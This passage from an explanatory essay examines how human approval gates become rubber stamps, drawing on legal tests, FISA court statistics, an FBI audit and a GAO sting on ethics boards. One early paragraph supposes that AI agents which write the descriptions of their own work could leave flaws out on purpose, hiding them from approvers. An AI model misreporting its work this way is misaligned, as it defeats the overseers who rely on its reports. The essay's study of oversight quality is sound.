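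Good prose makes rubber-stamping more likely. A language model can write equally smoothly whether it is right or wrong, whereas a tired colleague's careless memo often looks careless. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish substantive review, in which people question the evidence and reasoning, from ceremonial review, which is a formal sign-off. They report repeated warnings in the research that substantive review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do or the output is fluent enough.

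Approvers also depend on the proposer's account. If Omar summarizes his model's test results and Ruth reads only the summary, she won't learn about a flaw he missed or left out on purpose. She can catch only the problems he reported but misjudged. AI agents often do the work and also write the description of it, so an approver who reads only the description has the same problem.

The approval screen can favour approval. Approving often takes one click, while refusing requires written reasons. If the caseworker needs 20 minutes to write up a refusal, she loses the time for two and a half other cases. She may decide that a vague suspicion isn't worth that time, even though a second look is meant to follow up such suspicions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests requiring reasons for approvals too. This would make the effort more equal, at least until people start pasting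 the same sentence into every approval.

Finally, each approver may believe that somebody else has done the checking. Two approvers who each independently catch 80% of flaws would miss only 4%. But if each relaxes because she trusts the other, and both catch only 30%, together they miss 49%. A single approver who knew that nobody would check after her would have missed 20%. Adding signatures can therefore make a gate weaker, even though it looks stricter.

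### When the approver takes the blame

David signed the release, so he is the obvious person to blame if it goes wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the person absorbs the blame and protects the technological system.

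Elish's main historical example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

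The operators made the accident worse, which Elish doesn't deny, but they acted on misleading readings in a control room that somebody else had designed. Managers had also ignored persistent trouble with the filters, one of which clogged that morning and started the accident. Early news coverage still blamed human error.

An approver can easily be put in the same position as these operators, who weren't approving anything. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends medicines a patient shouldn't take. The nurse whose job has become checking the chatbot gets the blame for missing the error. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) explicitly connects this problem to rubber-stamping, and describes it as especially likely when a rule requires a human in the loop but the human's part is little more than a stamp.

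The blame can be legal as well as moral, because the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue. To judge moral blame, *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) suggests considering whether the person could practically have acted differently and understood the situation well enough. If not, blaming her is unfair. *Meaningful human control* (2021) similarly holds that a person's responsibility should match her ability and authority to control the system.

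By these standards David deserves little blame for the release, and Ben would deserve a lot if one of his unread approvals caused harm. The caseworker with eight minutes per case is harder to judge. She didn't choose her workload, but she may have known for months that her approvals meant very little and kept signing them. She would have a much better defence if she had told her manager so in writing.

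### Legal tests of meaningful human involvement

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may not normally leave a decision entirely to software if it has legal or similarly significant effects on somebody, as an automatic refusal of credit does. A lender can't avoid this rule by paying somebody to click "confirm" on every refusal, according to guidelines that EU regulators adopted in 2017, which Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*. Human involvement has to be meaningful, so the decision still counts as solely automated if the reviewer rubber-stamps every score.

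In August 2026 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 under Article 22. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings between 2018 and 2022. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* reports the regulator's view that human review must be effective and able to change the outcome, which is mainly a test of whether the reviewer has the power to refuse.

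Uber has appealed. The company called the fine disproportionate and said its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. If the regulator has the facts right, this is an easy case, because no human took part in the decisions.

The EU Court of Justice held in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank that uses it "draws strongly" on it. The bank can't necessarily avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an employee take the final step.

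SCHUFA comes closest to testing independence, since it concerns how far the final decision depends on the machine's output. But it differs from the counterfactual test. A bank may draw strongly on scores because they are accurate, and still employ people who would notice a score based on somebody else's debts. Carla would pass the SCHUFA test, because her random refusals don't draw on any score.

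The UK has kept the idea of meaningful involvement but relaxed the consequences of failing to provide it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in UK law from 5 February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The amended Data Protection Act uses the same words for law enforcement bodies in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards.

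The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March, gives the most detailed criteria. The human should review the decision while she can still affect the outcome, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the relevant data. Occasional spot checks aren't sufficient, because nobody looks at the other cases. An organisation may have good reasons to review only a sample, but it can't then claim that a human decided the rest.

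The consultation on this draft closed in May. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the ICO planned to publish the final guidance over the summer, with a statutory code to follow in 2027.

A reviewer can check some people's cases properly and rubber-stamp others. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool marks job applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager was trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. If the tool had wrongly marked a good candidate red, she probably wouldn't have noticed. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. Most of the employers it spoke to in its work on recruitment thought that their software only supported human decisions.

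Article 14 of the EU AI Act instead requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarises it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override or disregard it. McClune notes that the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, and that most companies now have until December 2027 to comply.

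Article 14 doesn't necessarily require an approval gate. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that an overseer doesn't have to take part in every decision, as long as she can monitor the system and intervene. She may protect people better than someone who confirms each case with little scrutiny. But Chaturvedi and colleagues found that research on the subject offers few practical criteria for telling substantive oversight under Article 14 from ceremonial oversight.

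| Legal test | Conditions it mainly tests | If human involvement falls short |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Power to change the outcome | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| SCHUFA judgment | Independence from the machine's output | The score itself can count as an automated decision |
| UK law, with the ICO's draft guidance | Power, competence and information | The organisation must apply safeguards, and some decisions remain off limits |
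| AI Act Article 14 | Power, competence and information, plus resistance to automation bias | The system doesn't meet the oversight requirement, once it applies |

These tests mostly cover what a reviewer is able to do, probably because training records and job descriptions are easier to inspect than how she would have handled a flawed case. They address the reviewer's time less directly, although the ICO's recruitment work treats a high volume of applications as a risk.

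In 2019 the ICO thought reviewers should be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding an AI system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The criteria in the 2026 draft don't include this protection, though the ICO says its list isn't exhaustive. The protection would be worth restoring, because a reviewer who has the authority to refuse but expects to be punished for it may well behave much like David.

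## What approval and rejection counts can and cannot show

Anna read all 30 of her proposals and Ben opened none of his, but both their records show 30 approvals and no refusals. Regulators, journalists and even board members often have little more than this kind of record to go on. It doesn't show how many proposals were flawed and should have been refused, and without that number it is hard to tell whether an approver read them.

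### One equation with three unknowns

The *rejection rate*, r, is the share of an approver's decisions that are refusals. It depends on two chances from the previous section: d, the chance that she refuses a flawed proposal (her *detection rate*), and f, the chance that she refuses a sound one. It also depends on the *base rate*, p, the share of proposals that are flawed.

Refusals of flawed proposals make up p·d of her decisions. Sound proposals are 1 − p of the total, so mistaken refusals add another (1 − p)·f:

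r = p·d + (1 − p)·f

People also quote the *approval-to-rejection ratio*, which is (1 − r)/r, where r is the rejection rate. A rejection rate of 3% gives about 32 approvals for every rejection. The rejection rate can be recovered as 1/(ratio + 1), so the two measures contain the same information, but the ratio exaggerates small differences. If an approver rejects five proposals in 1,000 instead of ten, her ratio rises from 99 to 199, and if she rejects none, it is undefined.

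Knowing only r leaves one equation with three unknowns, and very different approvers can satisfy it. Suppose Elena and Frank each decide on 1,000 proposals. Elena works with careful teams, so only 1% of the proposals she reviews are flawed. She catches 90% of the flawed ones and wrongly refuses 2.1% of the sound ones. Of the proposals Frank reviews, 20% are flawed. He catches 14% of the flawed ones and wrongly refuses 0.25% of the sound ones.

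| | Elena | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| **Flawed proposals received** | 10 | 200 |
| **Flawed proposals refused** | 9 | 28 |
| **Flawed proposals approved** | 1 | 172 |
| **Sound proposals refused** | 21 | 2 |
| **Total refusals** | 30 | 30 |

Elena and Frank both have a rejection rate of about 3%, so their totals make them look equally strict. But only one of Elena's 970 approvals is flawed, compared with 172 of Frank's. Anthropic's 97% approval rate for its AI agents' proposals could come from reviewers like either of them.

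Checking their refusals would make the comparison more misleading. Nine of Elena's 30 refusals were right, compared with 28 of Frank's, so Frank would look like the better judge. A company could easily end up checking only refusals, because proposers complain about refusals and hardly anybody complains about an approval. To find out what its approvers miss, a company has to re-examine some of the proposals they approved.

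### When a count is informative

If the share of proposals that are flawed (p) is known, the rejection rate (r) puts an upper limit on the share of flawed proposals an approver catches (d). She can't catch more flawed proposals than she rejects, so p·d can't exceed r, and d can't exceed r/p. If an independent audit found that 20% of the proposals Frank reviewed were flawed, his 3% rejection rate would mean that he caught at most 15% of the flawed ones. The auditors could work this out without looking at any of his individual decisions.

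A complete absence of refusals can be even more informative. Suppose an independent audit finds that 5% of proposals are flawed, and an approver is supposed to catch 80% of those. She should refuse at least 4% of the proposals she sees, so the chance that she would make 200 decisions in a row without a refusal is at most 0.96²⁰⁰, or about 0.03%. That chance reaches 5% only if she catches about 30% of the flawed proposals or fewer. If she does go 200 decisions without a refusal, either she is missing most of the flawed proposals or the audit's 5% rate doesn't apply to the ones she sees.

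The audit's flaw rate may not apply to the proposals she reviews. The auditors may have counted flaws that her review isn't meant to catch, or examined riskier proposals than the ones she gets. The calculation also assumes that flaws occur independently, but one bad month may produce most of them. The audit has a margin of error too. If it found five flawed proposals out of 100, the true share could plausibly be 2%, in which case a good approver would go 200 decisions without a refusal about 4% of the time. That is still unusual, but it isn't enough evidence to justify dismissing someone.

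Changes in the rejection rate can also help show whether an approver's refusals are a real check. If she rejects flawed proposals at a higher rate (d) than sound ones (f), her overall rejection rate, r = f + p(d − f), should rise as the share of flawed proposals (p) grows. If a team halves its testing before a launch and the approver's rejection rate doesn't move, somebody should find out why. A company can also plant flaws among the real proposals, which gives it a known p.

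### Too few decisions to count

The same arithmetic is much less helpful at gates that are rarely used. If an approver has approved all ten proposals she has decided on, her true rejection rate could still be as high as 26%, because someone who rejects 26% of proposals has about a 5% chance of approving ten in a row (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The table gives the highest rejection rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with a record of no rejections.

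| Decisions without a refusal | True rejection rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Even Anna's and Ben's 30 approvals are compatible with a rejection rate of nearly one in ten.

Approvers of frontier models will rarely build up a longer record than that. At one Risk Report every three to six months, Anthropic's two approvers would take two and a half to five years to decide on ten, and by then one of them may well have left. Even one refusal in nine decisions would leave the true rejection rate uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 48%.

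For gates like these, reading the file on each decision makes more sense than calculating a percentage. Ten files are few enough to read, and they may show what the approver asked for and what changed as a result.

### A court that almost never refuses

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probably has the best-known approval record of any gate. It rules on requests to wiretap or search people under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, and its judges hear only the government's side. *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* (Clarke, 2014) reports that federal agencies submitted 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012 and the judges denied eleven, a rejection rate of 0.03%.

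According to Lawfare, critics treat the tiny share of refusals in this record as proof that the court is a rubber stamp, while people with first-hand experience of the process insist that it is not. Both views fit the formula. A very low r means that p·d is very low, so either few flawed requests reached the judges or the judges refused few of the flawed ones.

In a July 2013 letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, explained that the usual figures cover only final applications, by which point most of the argument is over (Walton, 2013). The government normally submits a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff reviews it, often phones the government with questions, and writes the judge an analysis of its weaknesses. After the staff pass on the judge's preliminary view, the government can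 add information, change the request, ask for a hearing, submit the application unchanged or drop it.

This kind of filtering can hide nearly all of an approver's work. Suppose a team sends an approver 100 drafts, 20 of them flawed, and she identifies 16 of the flawed ones. The team fixes ten of those and withdraws the other six. It then submits the remaining 94 for formal approval, including the four flawed ones she missed, and she approves them all. Her official rejection rate is zero, although she caught 80% of the flawed drafts.

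But an approver who does nothing can have the same record if somebody else filters the drafts. The government's own lawyers also review surveillance requests before the court sees them. To credit the judges with the filtering, we need to know how often requests were changed or dropped because of them.

Walton's first estimate, sent in October 2013, was that the court's questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters over the previous three months. These were changes to either the information the government provided or the powers it received, and did not include corrections of typing errors. Walton thought the period was typical but admitted that it can be a judgement call whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it.

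The figure is strong evidence that the judges didn't approve everything without looking, but it doesn't show how good their scrutiny was. The law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO that the number was "practically useless" without a better sense of what kind of resistance the court was putting up. The total would rise by one whether a judge shortened a wiretap by a month or discovered that the government had the wrong suspect.

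Walton also pointed out that judges had refused only five of 13,593 applications for wiretaps in ordinary criminal cases between 2008 and 2012, or about 0.04%. He said their approval rate was higher than the surveillance court's, but going by denials alone, the two rates are almost identical. The privacy group EPIC's table *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022* lists three full or partial rejections in nearly 8,400 surveillance applications over the same years, which is also about 0.04%. Walton may have been counting withdrawn applications as well.

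The comparison suggests that the surveillance court isn't unusually lenient. It doesn't show that either kind of judge is careful, since both could be rubber stamps. Clarke found similarly lopsided results in other proceedings where only one side appears, and argues that the debate should be about the trade-offs of such proceedings in general. In most AI approvals, too, the team that wants the release presents the evidence, and nobody has the job of arguing against the release.

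### The same year, counted in two ways

Congress required fuller statistics in 2015. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts now counts a proposed application as denied if the government drops it after learning that the court won't grant it as it stands. The Justice Department still counts only final applications, but its annual letter includes both sets of figures. The latest letter, from the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), gives these results for 2025:

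| | Final applications | Proposed applications |
|---|---|---|
| **Total** | 250 | 257 |
| **Approved without changes to the order** | 242 | 157 |
| **Approved with changes to the order** | 8 | 82 |
| **Denied in part** | None reported | 15 |
| **Denied in full** | 0 | 3 |

(The left-hand column leaves out four applications that asked only for physical searches.)

The court changed 3% of the government's requests and refused none by one count, but changed or at least partly refused 39% by the other. Both counts are accurate, and a company could honestly publish either kind about its own approvers.

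Even the fuller count leaves out some of the court's influence. The Administrative Office records a modification only if the proposed order changes, for example because the judge shortens the surveillance or adds a reporting requirement. If a judge's question leads the government to add facts to its application, the proposed order may stay the same, in which case the request counts as granted without modification.

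A change in counting method can also look like a change in behaviour. In EPIC's table, rejections rise from five in 2015 to 34 in 2016, and modifications from 80 to 310, but EPIC switched to the courts' statistics in 2016. After news outlets reported that the court had rejected a record number of applications in 2017, emptywheel's *Contrary to Reports, We Cannot Say FISC Rejected a Record Number of* (2018) objected that the new standard was only two and a half years old, so it couldn't support comparisons with earlier decades.

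Even with a consistent method, a change in the numbers is hard to interpret. The court altered or at least partly refused 26% of surveillance and search requests in 2024 and 39% in 2025. With around 300 requests in 2024 and 257 in 2025, chance alone probably doesn't explain the increase. The judges may have become stricter, or the requests weaker. In March 2026 a former chief judge said that the court frequently pushes back and makes agencies modify their requests (Swift, 2026, *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*), which is consistent with either explanation.

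### What the judges could not see

None of these counts includes flaws that the judges could not have noticed. When they decide whether there is enough reason to suspect someone, they rely on the government's assurance that its facts are right, because the evidence behind those facts stays with the FBI.

The FBI introduced the Woods Procedures in 2001 to check the facts in its applications, after the court complained about errors in 75 of them. The agent must keep a file with a document supporting every factual statement in an application. A supervisor then reviews the file and signs a form confirming that it supports every statement.

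To examine how well this worked, the Justice Department inspector general's auditors visited eight FBI offices and selected 29 applications that the court had approved between the 2015 and 2019 financial years. Their *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) reports that the FBI had broken its own rules in all 29 and couldn't find the original file for four. The Justice Department later told the court about 209 errors in 27 of them. The auditors found another 209 statements without proper support in the file, though the FBI said it had since located the evidence elsewhere.

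Many of the errors were small, such as a wrong date. The Department considered four material, meaning relevant to whether the court had sufficient grounds to approve the surveillance. One application stated that the target had expressed support for an organisation, but left out evidence that the target had done so to provoke the police. The Department concluded that none of the 209 errors had affected the court's findings. It was judging its own applications, and the inspector general took no position on how serious the errors were.

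The value the audit gives for the missing p depends on what counts as a flaw. If any factual error counts, 27 of the 29 applications were flawed, or 93%. If only material errors count, three were, or 10%. If an application is flawed only when its errors would have changed the decision, then by the Department's account none was. Any organisation that wants to measure an approver's detection rate has to define a flaw first, preferably before anyone knows the results.

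The auditors also didn't choose the applications at random, so these percentages may not hold for the thousands of others. Even if a random sample of 29 applications had no decisive errors, the true rate of such errors could still be nearly 10%. Because the court had approved all 29, the sample can't show how many flawed applications the judges stopped.

The audit does provide evidence about a different approval step, inside the FBI. Supervisors had signed off on the files, but the files generally didn't show how thoroughly they had reviewed them. The auditors thought the widespread problems raised serious questions about whether those reviews were adequate. If a supervisor signed without checking, a judge who trusted the supervisor's work could read the whole application and still approve one that contained a false statement.

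Ruth would be in the same position if she relied on Omar's summaries. She might send back a quarter of his proposals with excellent questions, giving her a record much like the court's, and still approve a release based on a wrong number.

### Better things to count

A company can learn more from its approval log if the log begins when an approver first sees a proposal. It could record whether she approved the proposal unchanged, asked for changes, approved it with conditions or refused it, and whether the team withdrew it after hearing her concerns. Keeping both the first draft and the final version would let an auditor see what changed. The log should also give the reason for each change, so that corrections the team made on its own aren't credited to the approver.

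Conditional approvals need another entry showing whether anyone met the condition. Without one, Ruth's conditional approval of the March model would look careful in most statistics even if nobody made the fix.

Separate figures for each type of request can reveal differences that a total hides. In 2012 the surveillance court denied none of the 1,789 applications that involved electronic surveillance and none of the 212 for business records, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2013). The rejection rate was therefore zero for both types, but the court modified 40 orders in the surveillance cases (about 2%) and 200 in the business records cases (94%).

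Edits can also become less common for reasons that have little to do with the approver's vigilance. EPIC's table shows that the court modified 141 of 178 business records requests in 2013 but only four of 170 in 2014. The table doesn't explain the fall, but the government may have started to include the terms that judges kept adding. If so, the court had as much effect as before with far fewer edits.

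Comparing the people who hold a role is most useful if the company assigns proposals to them at random. Suppose Ines and a colleague each decide on 500 proposals of the same type, and Ines refuses 45 while the colleague refuses five. Random assignment makes it very unlikely that Ines received worse proposals, so the two are applying different standards. The counts don't show whose standard is better, because Ines may be refusing sound proposals. An auditor could find out by re-examining a sample of each person's decisions. If teams can choose their approver, the comparison is much less useful, since teams with weak proposals will probably go to the more lenient one.

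The company could also compare decisions made when the queue was short with those made when it was long. Suppose 5% of proposals are flawed in both cases and the approver almost never refuses a sound one. If she refuses 4% of proposals on quiet days and 1% on busy days, she catches about 80% of the flawed ones on quiet days and about 20% on busy days. But she may be busiest just before a launch, when the proposals are different, so the company should compare similar proposals.

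Review time is useful mainly for spotting approvals that were too quick. A 12,000-word test report takes about 50 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. An approver who opens it for the first time and approves it two minutes later hasn't read it all. If she keeps it open for an hour, she may have read it carefully or been doing something else.

The more ways a company divides its data, the fewer decisions each group contains. If it splits 200 decisions among four approvers and five types of request, each group has an average of ten. As the earlier table shows, finding no refusals in a group of ten proves very little. A company with few decisions should choose the one or two comparisons that matter most and examine individual cases for the rest.

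### Why a target for rejections would spoil the measure

A company that finds a low rejection rate suspicious might set a minimum, such as requiring approvers to refuse at least 5% of proposals. That target is too high for Elena's proposals, of which only 1% are flawed. An approver who catches all ten flawed proposals in 1,000 would still have to refuse 40 sound ones to reach it. For Frank's proposals, of which 20% are flawed, the target is far too low, because an approver could meet it by catching 50 of the 200 flawed proposals in 1,000 and letting the other 150 through.

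A target rejection rate would also reward the wrong approvers. Ben could meet it by refusing every twentieth proposal without opening any. Anna would miss it if every proposal she reviewed was sound, and advice that helped the teams improve would lower her rate. Proposers could help her meet the target by submitting a few obviously bad proposals, or by resubmitting a refused one with one word changed. The company would then have more refusals but no more protection, and it could no longer use the rejection rate to find out whether anyone was checking.

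A maximum refusal rate causes similar trouble. If 5% of proposals are flawed and a manager complains whenever refusals exceed 2%, even an approver who spots every flaw has to approve 30 of the 50 flawed proposals in every 1,000 to avoid complaints. The approver will probably treat the 2% as a target even if the manager never calls it one.

The best argument for requiring a minimum number of refusals is that it might protect a timid approver. Refusing a senior colleague is easier if she can say she has to refuse somebody. But this only helps if she refuses the right proposals, and a company could protect her more directly by promising that nobody will penalise her for a reasoned refusal.

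An unusual rejection rate works better as a reason to review some decisions than as a score. But approvers may learn that they can avoid an audit by refusing a proposal now and then, so the company should also audit some approvers at random, including those whose numbers look normal.

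## What organisations' records show about rubber-stamping

When an organisation's records show almost no refusals, further investigation can turn up anything from slightly more reason to suspect rubber-stamping to near proof of it.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, as Anna's and Ben's identical records showed. Clerks in Poland seldom changed the category a computer assigned to an unemployed person, and Spanish police seldom changed the risk scores that the VioGén system computed in domestic-violence cases, but we can't tell from either fact how often the computer was right. In a 2020 study of child-welfare screening by De-Arteaga and others, staff resisted bad scores, which is better evidence of their attention than any override rate.

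A high approval rate is stronger evidence of rubber-stamping if the approver also decided too quickly to have examined the proposals. That speed shows there was no real review, but it doesn't show that anything flawed got through. The evidence is strongest when an approver with a high approval rate is known to have approved proposals with flaws that a careful person would have caught.

Two American scandals left unusually full records of rubber-stamping. In one, investigators sent a dangerous proposal to research ethics boards to see which would approve it. In the other, bank employees described signing hundreds of sworn statements a day.

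### One bad proposal, three boards

In the United States, an *institutional review board* must approve most medical experiments on people before they can begin. It has at least five members, including a scientist and a non-scientist, and it can approve a study, require changes or reject it. Many boards belong to universities, while others, known as independent boards, are private businesses that charge for their reviews.

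The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested the system between January 2008 and March 2009. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how the GAO's undercover team invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a gel for women recovering from surgery. The team, which had no medical expertise, put together a deliberately vague study plan, or *protocol*, from material on the internet and sent it to three independent boards.

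Two of the boards wouldn't approve it. One noticed that the protocol mentioned animal tests and asked for the results, which didn't exist. A member of the other called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". That board asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions, and had many questions about when and where the study would take place.

The third board, Coast IRB in Colorado, asked for a simpler consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand. It then approved the study unanimously.

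The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the transcript of a March 2009 hearing, gives the best account of how Coast reached that decision. The surgical team would have left up to a litre of the gel in each patient's abdomen. The protocol described only 2.5% of the gel. The doctor mainly responsible for the review told his colleagues that it was "probably very safe", although nobody at Coast had seen any of the data the protocol cited.

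The fictitious company also claimed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the gel for sale. A doctor on the board wondered whether this was true, but nobody checked. He told the other members by email that the answer wouldn't affect his recommendation. The board's chair later told the committee's staff that she had relied on the recommendation and voted yes without reading the whole protocol.

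We rarely get such direct evidence on the counterfactual test. One approver had thought of a possible flaw and said he would approve the study even if the flaw was real. At least one of the seven votes also just followed the doctor's, so together they provided much less protection than seven separate reviews would have.

### What Coast's earlier approvals add

The committee had asked Coast for its decisions over the previous five years. Representative Edward Markey read out the totals from the company's documents. Coast had approved all 356 protocols it reviewed, and its members had cast all but one of their 2,492 votes in favour.

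Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, disputed this. He said the company had approved more studies than that and suggested that Markey was looking at figures from its audits. He also believed Coast had turned some protocols down, but didn't know how many. He said it had audited 50 to 60 protocols in the previous three years and reversed some of the original approvals. The committee asked him for a complete list, so the figure of 356 is best treated as contested.

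Even if the count is right, 356 approvals without a refusal prove little about rubber-stamping on their own. The true rejection rate could still be as high as 0.8%. Coast may also have had researchers correct their protocols before the vote, as the surveillance court's staff did with wiretap requests.

The near-unanimous votes are more suspicious than the number of approvals. A board that resolves every problem before it votes will seldom refuse a study, but seven people who each form their own view of a risky experiment should sometimes disagree. One dissent in 2,492 votes suggests that the members mostly weren't forming separate views. The chair's account of her own vote also suggests this.

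In the fictitious study, we also know that a flaw got through. Even a good board can miss a subtle flaw after a careful search, but Coast's members approved a substance without finding out what most of it was.

There is no good figure for the time Coast spent on each decision. The company advertised its speed, and Dueber had told the committee's staff that members decided within 24 to 48 hours of receiving a protocol. At the hearing he said a week had passed between the preliminary and final approvals of the gel. These elapsed times don't show how long anyone spent reading. Kutz notes that a 1996 GAO report found that some other boards spent only one or two minutes on each review.

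### Coast's defence

Dueber told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the GAO had defrauded an innocent company. He said Coast had spent over $100,000 defending itself and would lay off at least five people as a result. In his view, the board had done everything the FDA's rules required, and it had no reason to check whether the company or its doctor existed because nobody had submitted a fraudulent study before.

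He had a point about the fraud. Kutz reports that none of the three boards questioned the researcher's invented career or his forged licence. The licence was dated 1990, and according to one member of Congress, Virginia makes doctors renew theirs every two years. The two boards that refused the study also missed this flaw, which was visible on the licence, so although they were a real check on the experiment's safety, they apparently did not provide one on the identity of the person running it.

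Dueber's other defence was that the gel was safe. He produced a report that an outside toxicology laboratory had finished the day before the hearing. Coast had no such report when it approved the study. The laboratory also can't have known what was in most of the gel, because the investigators had never decided. An approval can be a rubber stamp even when the proposal is sound, as Ben's 30 approvals showed.

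ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* quotes Coast as later conceding that it now saw "vulnerabilities" in a system it had thought well protected. Dueber had already told Congress that Coast would start to verify doctors' licences, companies and claims of FDA clearance. After the committee's letter arrived, a few of his staff established in only three or four hours that the company, its phone numbers and its licences were fake.

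### Why two boards refused

All three boards received much the same protocol, and none met the researchers or visited a site. All three were private businesses, so the wish to please a paying customer can't by itself explain why only Coast approved it. The clearest difference is that the other two boards asked for evidence to support the protocol's claims, while Coast accepted the claims as they stood.

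Coast asked for changes, and the investigators rewrote the consent form. In a log that counted modifications, that would look like scrutiny. The rewriting may have been worthwhile, since patients need to understand what they are agreeing to, but a clear description of an experiment doesn't make it safe. The board had put its effort into the wording. The boards that Kutz mentions from 1996, whose reviews took a minute or two, also tended to concentrate on consent forms.

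As at the surveillance court, the refusals might not show up in the statistics. The manager of one board thought the protocol so poor that she didn't intend to put it to the members, and the investigators withdrew it from both boards before further review.

The test doesn't show what share of ethics boards are rubber stamps. The investigators chose three boards whose initial paperwork looked less burdensome than others', so the sample wasn't typical. Even in a random sample, one failure in three would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Dueber fairly asked why they hadn't tested 40 or 50 boards, but a larger sample wouldn't explain his own board's vote.

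### Looking for the approver who says yes

The investigators told all three boards in their first emails that they were shopping around for one. Once they had Coast's approval, they could have ignored the other two boards' refusals, which the law didn't require them to disclose to anybody.

This can badly weaken oversight even when each approver is quite good. Suppose each board catches 80% of dangerous studies, and the boards make mistakes independently. A researcher with a dangerous study has a 20% chance of approval from one board. If she can apply to three and needs only one approval, her chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. An AI company would have the same problem if teams could choose among several release approvers and try another after a refusal.

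The FDA had considered making researchers disclose earlier refusals but dropped the idea in January 2006, having found little evidence that shopping among boards was a problem. An FDA official, Joanne Less, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that applying to several boards can be legitimate, for example when a company wants to start sooner, and that sharing every decision among dozens of boards could overwhelm them. Coast sent the investigators a coupon for a free review, worth $1,300, with the slogan "Coast through your next study", and noted in the small print that they could try another board at the same time.

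Less also explained that a real company couldn't lawfully have started the trial with Coast's approval alone, because a device this risky needed the FDA's permission too. That is somewhat reassuring, but Coast's minutes show that its members took the supposed FDA clearance as evidence that they didn't need to assess the risk. If they thought the FDA had already assessed it, a dishonest company could get a real approval from one reviewer by inventing an approval from another.

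### The office that registered a dog

The investigators also tested the Department of Health and Human Services, which keeps a register of ethics boards, by registering a made-up board. Its president was a three-legged dog named Trooper, and the other names they used included April Phuls, Timothy Wittless and a town called Chetesville, Arizona. The department put the board on its public list and then approved an *assurance*, a promise to follow the federal rules, for the fictitious device company. A company must make this promise before it can apply for research funds.

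According to Kutz, three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month. Each employee therefore had about 200 filings a month, and perhaps 45 minutes for each filing if they did nothing else. That is plenty of time to notice Chetesville, but probably not enough to judge whether a board is competent, which the law required the department to consider before approving an assurance.

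Officials replied that they checked whether applications were complete, not whether they were true. Jerry Menikoff, who ran the responsible office, told Congress that registration was never meant as an endorsement and compared the register to a phone book. A 1998 inspector general's report had recommended a simple system of this kind because the older, slower checks weren't protecting patients. The investigators hadn't applied for federal money, and Menikoff thought a fake study would have had great difficulty getting it because expert panels review those applications closely.

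So the department had chosen a light review deliberately and might have defended it on those grounds, but other people didn't know how light it was. One of the boards that rejected the gel said the assurance number had made the company look credible. A real company sent the dog's board a protocol for a trial involving invasive surgery. Its research coordinator said it chose the board for its low price and quick turnaround. The investigators declined the work and destroyed the documents.

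### Ethics boards since the test

The FDA sent Coast IRB a warning letter on 14 April 2009, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *IRB Found Coasting Through*. Coast suspended new approvals and promised reforms, but then decided to close and hand over its roughly 300 active trials to other boards (CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*).

FDA inspectors had visited Coast several times before the undercover test and found only minor violations. In March 2008 they issued a warning about a more serious problem, after learning that the company had let someone with only a high school education carry out a fast-track review. Inspectors usually pull two or three studies and check how the board handled them. This is more likely to reveal an unqualified reviewer than a qualified one who isn't reading the studies. The doctors who approved the gel seven months after the warning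 were well qualified.

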